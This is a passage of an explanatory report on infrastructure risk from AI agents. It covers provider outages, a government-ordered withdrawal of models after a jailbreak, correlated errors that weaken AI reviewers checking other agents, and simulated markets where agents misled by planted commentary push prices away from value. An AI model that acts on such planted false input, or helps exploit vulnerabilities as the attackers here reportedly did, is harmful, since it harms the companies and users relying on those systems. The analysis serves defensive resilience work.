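On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon, but this did not protect them because the setting did not apply to the data files that contained the error.

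CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many machines could not start properly to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, in some cases over several days. A central repair only helps if the broken systems can still receive it. An AI agent running on one of those machines could not have fixed that machine either.

*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an estimate that 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. One flaw arose when a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment. PHP could then leave behind half-finished data and later treat it as valid, which let an attacker run code on the server without logging in.

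A PHP developer had found the first signs of this problem in 2024, after an outside security audit. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team considered several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team was small, decided by consensus and knew of no way to exploit the flaw, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The repair became the top priority on August 11, 2026, when the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying problem. A repair that protects most of the web can depend on a few people who have many other duties.

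Word of the flaws leaked a day before the release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon found an attempted attack from October 17, four days before the patches were available. Cloudflare, an internet company, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution.

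Nobody had reported mass exploitation by October 26. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* says that one laboratory recorded more than 50,000 attack requests, but the confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had configured to be easy targets. Three days later, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, wrote that one security company had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, said that attackers had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on October 23 and 24. They had found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet and narrowed them to 240 that suited their code.

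Small differences between servers probably limited the damage. The servers all used PHP, but with different versions, web servers and memory settings. Greig reports that dozens of experts expected that attackers would have to tailor most attacks to the target. AI could make this tailoring easier. Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, although this does not establish how much the models contributed.

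Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins does not settle the question, because fast repairs and precautionary shutdowns may have helped keep it small.

The repair did not protect everyone, either, because many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP. In November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported repairs for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the original repair for PHP2Shell was incomplete. Companies that had updated promptly in October therefore had to update again.

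The two incidents support opposite conclusions about how fast companies should install updates. CrowdStrike's customers would have been safer if the update had reached a few machines first, whereas PHP's users were safer the sooner they installed the fix. AI agents with permission to install software could close a flaw like PHP2Shell at thousands of companies within minutes, but they could spread a faulty update just as quickly.

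### Outages and withdrawals at model providers

Model providers are a newer layer of shared infrastructure, and they have had both short outages and a sudden withdrawal in 2026. On November 23, requests to Anthropic's models began returning errors at 09:50 UTC. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), an outage tracker's page, quotes an official notice that listed Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and "other Claude models". Anthropic released a fix after 18 minutes, and the service looked normal after an hour and 18 minutes. The problem affected both the coding agent Claude Code and the chat website. The outage was probably partial, since the tracker never rated it worse than "some users report problems".

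An incident four days earlier lasted 23 minutes, and its official title named only Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 19 November 2026* (2026). But the notice about the fix referred to "other Claude models", so the fault may have affected more than those two.

The tracker records which products had errors, but not what happened to tasks that agents had already begun, which would matter most for judging the risk. An hour without a coding agent may only delay a programmer, while an interrupted repair on a live system could leave customers without service.

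On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* that Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, Americans included. The government issued the order because a jailbreak, a way around a model's restrictions, let users search for weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too.

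*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had launched the models only three days before the order. Few companies can have moved important operations onto them by then, so the effect on agents was probably small. The same order a year after launch could have stopped agents at thousands of companies at once. A withdrawal is also harder to plan for than an outage, because engineers can usually fix a fault within hours, but customers cannot tell how long a government order will last. If Anthropic was right about its competitors, switching providers would not have removed the risk of a similar order.

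Providers can also change a model's behaviour without meaning to. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic took weeks to find them all and later admitted that its tests had not picked up the decline users were reporting. A company that depends on the model is less able to notice such a change. It can see that its agent made a poor decision, but agents make poor decisions even when the model has not changed, and the company cannot see how other customers' agents are behaving.

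Planned changes are easier to handle, because providers commonly let customers stay on one version of a model for a while and test the next before switching. The time for testing can be short, though. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 was in use by mid-November.

### Losing an agent that runs a service

An outage may stop an agent with operational authority in the middle of a change, whereas users of a chatbot that goes down wait or look for the answer elsewhere.

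Suppose an agent is about to restart one of two servers that share a website's traffic. It first directs all visitors to the second server, and then its model provider goes down. The second server now carries twice its normal load and may fail, although nothing was wrong with it. The engineer on call sees an overloaded server and has to work out that an agent redirected the traffic deliberately, as the first step of a plan it never finished. Closing the agent's program would not help, because visitors would still go to the second server.

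The harness, the software around the model, can reduce this problem because it can follow fixed rules without the model. Engineers can program it to save the plan before each step and, if the model does not answer, to reverse the last step and call a person. Reversal works for redirected traffic but not for irreversible steps, such as a payment or a deletion.

The work also keeps arriving while the agent is down. If the agent normally handles two hundred alerts a night, someone else has to handle them, and the company may have reduced its night staff because it had the agent. The remaining engineers get less practice at routine repairs, and they have to resume doing them during an outage. If many companies use the same provider, they all need extra engineers on the same night and cannot easily borrow them from one another.

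The agent may be unavailable when the company needs it. If the model or the harness runs in the same cloud region as the website, a regional failure takes down both the website and the agent that should restore it. This could happen in an outage like the one AWS had in October 2025.

### Why a backup on the same provider is not enough

A company might set up a second agent to take over when the first one fails. If both use models from the same provider, they fail together whenever the whole provider goes down. Suppose each model is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, and provider-wide failures account for four fifths of that. Both agents are then unavailable at once for at least 35 hours a year. If they used two providers that fail independently, both would be unavailable at once for about 13 minutes a year.

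The incidents at Anthropic show the difference. On November 19, a company could perhaps have switched from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5. On November 23, switching would have helped little because the errors also affected Opus 5.5. In June, a company with Fable 5 as its main model and Mythos 5 as its backup would have lost both on the same day.

A second provider only helps if it does not depend on the same things as the first. Two model providers may rent computers in the same cloud region, and two agents with different models may use the same identity service to log in. The company therefore has to trace each agent's dependencies through each layer, which is difficult if its vendors do not disclose them. It also has to test the backup on real tasks, since instructions written for one model may not work as well with another. Even then, different models may make the same mistakes, so a backup that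 keeps running may not correct a bad decision by the first agent.

A backup agent also adds a security risk, because it needs credentials as powerful as the main agent's to take over at once, which gives attackers another account to steal. The company can instead issue the credentials only when the main agent fails, but then the identity service has to be working at that moment. For a service that can wait an hour, it may be simpler to have a person take over, if they have access and have recently practised the repair without the agent.

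## Do agents built on different models fail independently?

Researchers have tested in several ways whether models from different makers fail independently, and have found that they share far more mistakes than independence would allow. This matters when a company has a second agent check each change before it happens, for example to catch the first agent before it restarts the wrong server. Running the second agent on another maker's model should strengthen the check, because different training should lead to different mistakes, but the second agent may miss the mistakes that both models share.

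Even a modest overlap in the agents' errors makes them much more likely to fail together. Suppose three agents review the same change, and each gives a wrong verdict 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.01³ of cases, or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each agent's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a log format that every model misreads. That cause alone makes all three wrong in one in a thousand cases, and adding a fourth agent with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate. This is a common-mode failure, as in a cloud outage, except that the agents keep running and agree on the wrong answer.

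A majority vote loses less protection, because two independent errors were already enough to make it wrong. The chance of a wrong majority rises from about one in 3,400 to one in 800.

### Programs that separate people wrote

Long before AI agents existed, engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

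*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

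The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

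The students had made the same mistakes without copying one another. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong. They limited their conclusion to this one small program, and said that voting might still work but would be less reliable than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had done.

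Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. More than half of these 48 made no errors on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Geometry was again the main cause. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by agents from several makers.

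When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the 387. The worst groups still failed 419 times, presumably because two of their three members made the circle mistake.

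Testing can reveal an overlap like this, but it can hardly rule one out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures occur in fewer than one in a million trials, a company would need to run about three million trials without a joint failure.

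### What ten correlated agents are worth

The correlation between two agents' errors, written ρ, is 0 if one agent's errors give no information about the other's, and 1 if the two always err together.

Suppose *N* agents each estimate something, such as how much extra capacity a service needs, and the company uses the average. Each agent's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average, add up the covariances of all *N*² ordered pairs and divide by *N*². In *N* of these pairs an agent is paired with itself, which contributes σ². The other *N*(*N* − 1) contribute ρσ² each. This gives

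Var(average) = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks only the first term, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

If *n* agents were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/*n*. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for *n* gives the effective number of independent agents:

*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

This can never exceed 1/ρ.

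| Correlation ρ | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured where real models fall in this table. It tested four small open models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Agents on the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent agents. Agents on different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be worth about 2.2.

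The researchers also let agents on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, trade in a simulated prediction market, where the price of an answer reflects the traders' combined confidence in it. Ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. As the number of agents grew from 5 to 40, the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. These figures may be too pessimistic for other tasks, since a common misconception leads every model towards the same wrong answer.

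The effective number can also make a group look safer than it is. In the example of three reviewers with a tenth of their errors in common, ρ is about 0.1 and the effective number is 2.5, close to the 3 of fully independent reviewers, but all three are wrong together a thousand times as often as independent reviewers would be. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that the measure can also undervalue an extra check that helps only in the few cases where one vote decides the outcome, because it averages over all cases.

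### Different makers, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using published answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked at random.

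Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. They also agreed more often if both were accurate, even when they shared neither. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Shared errors make a model less reliable as a reviewer of other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

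In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated the effective number for nine models from seven makers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by several percentage points. The effective number for people on the original sentences was 5.8, so human judgments were also correlated, but much less.

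*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a legal test. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not show which model that is. A company can choose the best model only if it has already scored them all on similar tasks with known answers.

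The highest correlations come from a forecasting study, but they are partly a product of how it measured errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who know nothing and always say roughly 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both are about 0.5 too low when the event happens and about 0.5 too high when it does not. The reported correlations therefore reflect uncertainty that any forecaster would share, as well as mistakes peculiar to the models. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but these come from an earlier study that used different questions.

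The evidence closest to operations work concerns code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, then simulated votes among three or five of the resulting programs. Voting achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept. This matters for a live service because ordinary tests are likely to catch ordinary faults before release, leaving the agent to deal with unusual ones.

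### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Models might agree on wrong answers just because some questions are hard or one wrong option looks tempting. If so, random guessing is a poor baseline for judging how much they agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) analyses answers from HELM and Hugging Face using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. This adjustment alone sharply reduces the excess correlation between models or even reverses it.

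Kohli also adjusted for question difficulty but found that it explained little of the gap between the nine models' vote and what independent voters would have achieved. It accounted for about 7% of the gap in the main test. With a finer adjustment, it accounted for at most about a third of the gap on any of the three sets of questions.

The two analyses disagree largely because they define difficulty differently. Kohli treats a question as difficult if people disagreed about the answer, whereas *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model misreads a sentence that people find easy, the models have a shared blind spot under Kohli's definition, but under the other definition the sentence is simply difficult.

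Adjusting for task difficulty makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether similar training makes models alike. A company that wants its second agent to catch the first one's errors needs the unadjusted figure. Knight and Leveson argued in 1986 that what matters in operation is whether programs fail together, whatever the reason. The reason does affect the remedy, however. If a fault is hard for every model to diagnose from the available logs, adding a third model will not help, but better logs might.

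### Which differences help

If a model's maker is a poor guide, a company needs another way to choose models that fail independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared two measures of how much models differ. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much each pair of models differed in meaning and, using file compression, in structure. If two answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share patterns, and the models probably produced them in similar ways. Tieman and Markou corrected the compression measure for the length of the answers and the mix of characters in them.

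The researchers then checked how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. Pairs that differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers, but the relationship was modest. The partial correlation was about −0.2, and it fell to about −0.1 when they used better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers held structure constant. Two models can phrase an answer differently, or reach different conclusions in conversation, and still fail on the same questions.

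Tieman and Markou also picked groups of five models for their structural differences. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by equally capable groups. The researchers did not test agents that use tools.

Preference training may be one source of the overlap. Developers usually finish a model with this step, which trains it to give the kind of answer that people rate highly. Begin and colleagues examined Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions from before and after the step. The correlation among agents on the same model rose from 0.56 before preference training to 0.80 after it in the smaller version, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Because this comparison covers only copies of the same model, it does not establish that preference training also makes different developers' models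 more alike.

Giving agents different instructions is easier than building them on different models, but the evidence that it makes their failures more independent is mixed. When Begin and colleagues gave ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. In programming experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, changing the prompt had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed.

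Researchers also disagree about whether better models fail more alike. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models' failures overlapped least with those of other models. But the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions both models missed, which for two strong models are mostly hard ones, perhaps with a tempting wrong option. Nogueira and colleagues tested whether two programs failed the same tests more often than would be expected from how many tests each failed in total.

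Two models with more correlated errors can still fail together less often if each is wrong less often. Suppose two weak models are each wrong 20% of the time, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 40% of the time. They fail together 8% of the time. If two strong models are each wrong 5% of the time, and the other is also wrong in 60% of those cases, they fail together 3% of the time. The stronger pair is safer, as long as the company does not respond by giving it much more authority.

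### Correlated agents in a simulated market

The studies so far count wrong answers, but they don't show how similar agents affect a system they all act on. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulated financial markets. It divides each agent's action into a part that corrects the system, such as buying when the price is below the asset's true value, and a remainder. The remainder is the agent's response to everything else, such as recent price trends, its cash limits or the news. If the agents' remainders are independent, they cancel out in a large market. If they are correlated, a variance of ρσ² is left no matter how many agents trade, where σ² is the variance of each agent's remainder and ρ is the correlation between remainders.

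To measure this correlation, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They averaged five responses from each model to each scenario, subtracted the part that the price gap explained, and correlated what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher for pairs that scored better on two general capability tests unrelated to trading. It did not depend significantly on whether the two models came from the same company. The variance that could not cancel out was 0.010, about half of the 0.021 for a single model, so by the formula above even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

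The result about companies is weak evidence. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. Kim and colleagues had thousands of pairs and did find that models from the same company were more alike. The result about capability is stronger, but its 21 pairs reuse the same seven models, so they are not 21 separate observations. A correlated remainder does not always reflect mistakes, because two good traders may sensibly respond to a trend in the same way.

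Ross and colleagues then let agents trade a single asset for 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each market, the agents all ran on the same model and traded alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced more of the noise traders, and this held for all three models.

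When only agents traded, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini, the least capable model, produced the smallest gap because it placed the largest orders in response to a given gap. Similar behaviour helped here because the agents had sound information and all pushed the price towards value.

In the last experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the agents still tracked the true value better than noise traders did, and every order they placed pushed the price towards it. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. The price then moved further from the true value as the share of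 agents grew. With only agents in the market, the tracking error reached five to seven times the level with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

The experiment shows that a shared false belief can turn helpful agents into harmful ones, but it gives less evidence on whether the agents' similarity was to blame. Each market used only one model, so there was no mixed group to compare against. The paper's theory predicts that mixing models would help little when they all read the same false commentary. The noise traders also had an unfair advantage because they trade at random, so commentary cannot mislead them. Ross and colleagues changed the share of agents in the market but did not try increasingly large populations, so the experiment did not test the predicted limit on what extra agents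 can achieve.

### From test questions to infrastructure

Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether other systems behave like the markets they studied. For infrastructure, the answer depends mainly on whether the agents face the same situation at the same time.

In all the tests above, every model answers the same questions. The measured correlations are therefore most relevant to an agent that reviews another agent's work, because both consider the same problem. Agents at a hundred separate companies usually face different faults at different times, and then it matters little that they reason alike. They face the same problem only when something affects all of them, such as an outage at a shared cloud provider, a software update or a false status message.

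Suppose such an event reaches 100 companies, and each company's agent has a 1% chance of responding with a harmful change. On average one company suffers, whatever the correlation. But with *p* for the 1% chance, the variance of the number that suffer is

*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

which is about 1 if the agents are independent and about 40 if ρ is 0.4. If harm grows with the square of the number of companies affected, as in the earlier example of the shared platform, the expected harm is about twenty times as great. The value of 0.4 comes from tests with general questions and sentences, and nobody knows whether it holds for server faults.

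Errors also have less opportunity to cancel out in infrastructure than in a market, where one agent's mistaken purchase can offset another's mistaken sale. If an agent deletes a company's database, a more cautious agent at another company does not bring it back. The averaging argument fits decisions whose effects add up, such as how much capacity each agent requests from a shared service.

There is little direct evidence from operations work. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), eleven models diagnosed faults from a collection of 754 cases in two demonstration applications. The best results were 78% correct on one application and 68% on the other. These scores do not measure how often two models blame the same wrong component, though the raw answers could be used to find out. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gives a reason to expect some overlap, because it finds that models often describe the symptoms of a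 cloud incident correctly but then give a vague or invented cause. In one case, users could not upload files because of a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic, but the model blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue. A second model with the same tendency might well accept that explanation.

A company can get more protection from two imperfectly independent agents by stopping when they disagree than by having them vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs to control its signals and switched the lights to red whenever they disagreed. An operations team could likewise block a deletion unless two agents separately choose the same target, so that only an error they share gets through. Ji and colleagues found that agents given a vague instruction inferred a plausible target from what they could see, so two models that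 see the same list of servers may find the same wrong one plausible. They would then share errors more often than if they guessed at random. A check that uses different evidence, such as whether any customer traffic still reaches the server, does not depend on either model's guess.

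## How can agents that each do their job bring a system down?

AI agents can cause an outage through the way their actions affect one another, even if each agent follows sensible instructions and reasons correctly from what it sees. In a feedback loop, agents respond to changes that their own earlier actions helped cause. Delay makes this worse, because an agent may keep correcting a problem it has already fixed. In a race, the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Recovery can also overload a system, because postponed work arrives all at once.

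### Ten servers and two agents

Suppose a company runs a website on ten rented servers. Each can handle 100 units of traffic, and traffic is steady at 480 units, so the servers are 48% busy. A cost agent removes four servers when they are less than 50% busy, and a reliability agent adds four when they are more than 70% busy.

The cost agent removes four of ten servers. The remaining six are 80% busy, so the reliability agent adds four. Utilization falls back to 48%, so the cost agent removes four again. The agents repeat this cycle indefinitely, even though traffic has not changed.

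Seven, eight or nine servers would satisfy both agents, but steps of four skip those numbers. Going from ten servers to six multiplies use per server by 10/6, or about 1.67, while the highest use that both agents accept is only 1.4 times the lowest. If the cost agent removed two servers at a time, it would reach eight servers at 60% use, and both agents would stop.

Customers may not notice the swing, because six servers can carry the load. But suppose the agents check once a minute, their readings are a minute old, and a new server takes five minutes to start.

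| Minute | Reading | Action | Servers running | Load as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | Cost agent removes four | 6 | 80% |
| 1 | 48% | Cost agent removes four more | 2 | 240% |
| 2 | 80% | Reliability agent orders four | 2 | 240% |
| 3–6 | 240% | Reliability agent orders four each minute | 2 | 240% |
| 7 | 240% | The first four new servers start | 6 | 80% |

For six minutes, the website can handle less than half of its traffic. Meanwhile, the reliability agent orders twenty servers because its readings do not include servers that are still starting. Once those twenty are running, server use falls below 50% and the cost agent begins removing servers again.

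A third agent can cause an outage even when the readings are current. Suppose a routing agent sees ten servers at 48% and sends them 150 units of traffic from a busy site. Ten servers could carry the resulting 630 units, but the cost agent has just cut their number to six, which can carry only 600. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), by the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro, describes a similar hypothetical outage involving a performance agent, a cost agent and a routing agent. He expects that none of their logs would show an error.

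The overload can outlast its cause. Engineers call this a metastable failure, and it doesn't require AI. Software usually repeats a request that gets no answer in time. If it sends every request twice, 630 units become 1,260, more than even ten servers can carry. If the routing agent then takes its 150 units back, the remaining 480 still double to 960, which would overwhelm six servers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, where repeated requests helped sustain more than half of the failures.

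### A rule that both agents share

Making the agents wait between changes would slow the swing between six and ten servers but not stop it. A shared rule also has to limit changes according to their result. If it forbids any removal that would push use above 70%, the cost agent can remove two servers but not four. The wait then lets each agent see the effect of the last change before any agent makes another. Here it would have to be longer than six minutes, to cover both the start-up and the old reading.

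Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, tested a rule of this kind on a 5G phone network with simulated radio signals. One agent gave time-sensitive traffic more capacity when delays grew, while an energy agent reduced the network's total capacity when much of it was idle. Both followed fixed rules and used no language model. The researchers also sketch a proof about delay. If an agent acts every *T* seconds, in steps of size δ, on information that is τ seconds old, it overshoots by at least

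δ⌈τ/*T*⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the cost agent, which acts every minute on readings a minute old, this gives the four extra servers that it removed in minute 1.

Once the network had settled, total capacity swung by an average of 8.4 out of 51 blocks without the shared rule and 0.4 with it. This difference is weaker evidence of a harmful interaction than it seems, because only the energy agent could change the total, and the researchers never ran that agent alone. Without the rule, traffic that wasn't time-sensitive missed its speed target less often with both agents running (40% of the time) than with only the time-sensitive traffic's agent (55%). With the rule, it missed the target only 0.3% of the time, but the time-sensitive traffic exceeded its delay limit 93% of the time, compared with 85% without the rule.

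### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage that disrupted Snapchat and Venmo began with a race between two conventional automated processes, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on, and software finds it through an address record. One process, the Planner, regularly writes new plans for these records. Three copies of the other, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the work continues if one copy fails.

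Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. But by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a faster Enactor had installed a much newer plan, which the slow one overwrote with its older plan. The faster Enactor then ran its routine cleanup of outdated plans and deleted the one now in use. This emptied the address record, so software could no longer find the database. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to fix it themselves.

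Vaccaro describes both processes as working correctly, but AWS calls the race a "latent defect". Each Enactor carried out its programmed steps. However, checking a plan only once is a poor design if applying it can take a long time.

Engineers restored the record at 2:25 a.m., after two hours and 37 minutes. The disruption continued for almost twelve more hours, mainly because of the recovery. A management system has to check each of AWS's physical servers every few minutes to renew a lease, and customers cannot start anything new on a server whose lease has expired. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so many leases had expired. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out and went back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers eventually cleared the queues by limiting new work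 and restarting parts of the system.

A backlog then built up in the system that sends network settings to new servers. Some servers entered service before their settings arrived, so they alternately failed and passed automatic health checks. The automation kept removing healthy machines and returning them, much like the two agents in the server example. The switching also slowed the health checks, so the automation removed more capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removal.

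### Data centres that protected themselves

A similar problem can arise between organisations. On July 10, 2024, equipment failed on a power line in Virginia. The line's controls cut the power and then tried several times to reconnect, in case the fault had cleared. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's power grid, reports that this caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds.

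Many data centres had controls that counted such dips. After three in a minute, the controls typically switched the data centre to backup power, where it stayed until a person switched it back. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, most of it at the third dip, and much of it did not return for hours. The reconnection attempts and the counters were each reasonable safeguards, but together they turned one broken line into a large, sudden loss of demand.

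DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60. Its headline is more alarming than NERC's findings. NERC concluded that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, although operators had to lower the voltage.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by the regional grid operator PJM, says that the initial loss of demand raised the voltage and this caused more data centres to disconnect, which would be a feedback loop. But the local utility's preliminary timeline places the second loss, of about 1,100 megawatts, only ten seconds after the line's last failed reconnection, so the high voltage may not have been the only cause.

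An official at PJM complained that data centres were "disconnecting too early". But if a data centre waited longer, most of the benefit would go to others, as with the firms on a shared platform.

### When the actors are language-model agents

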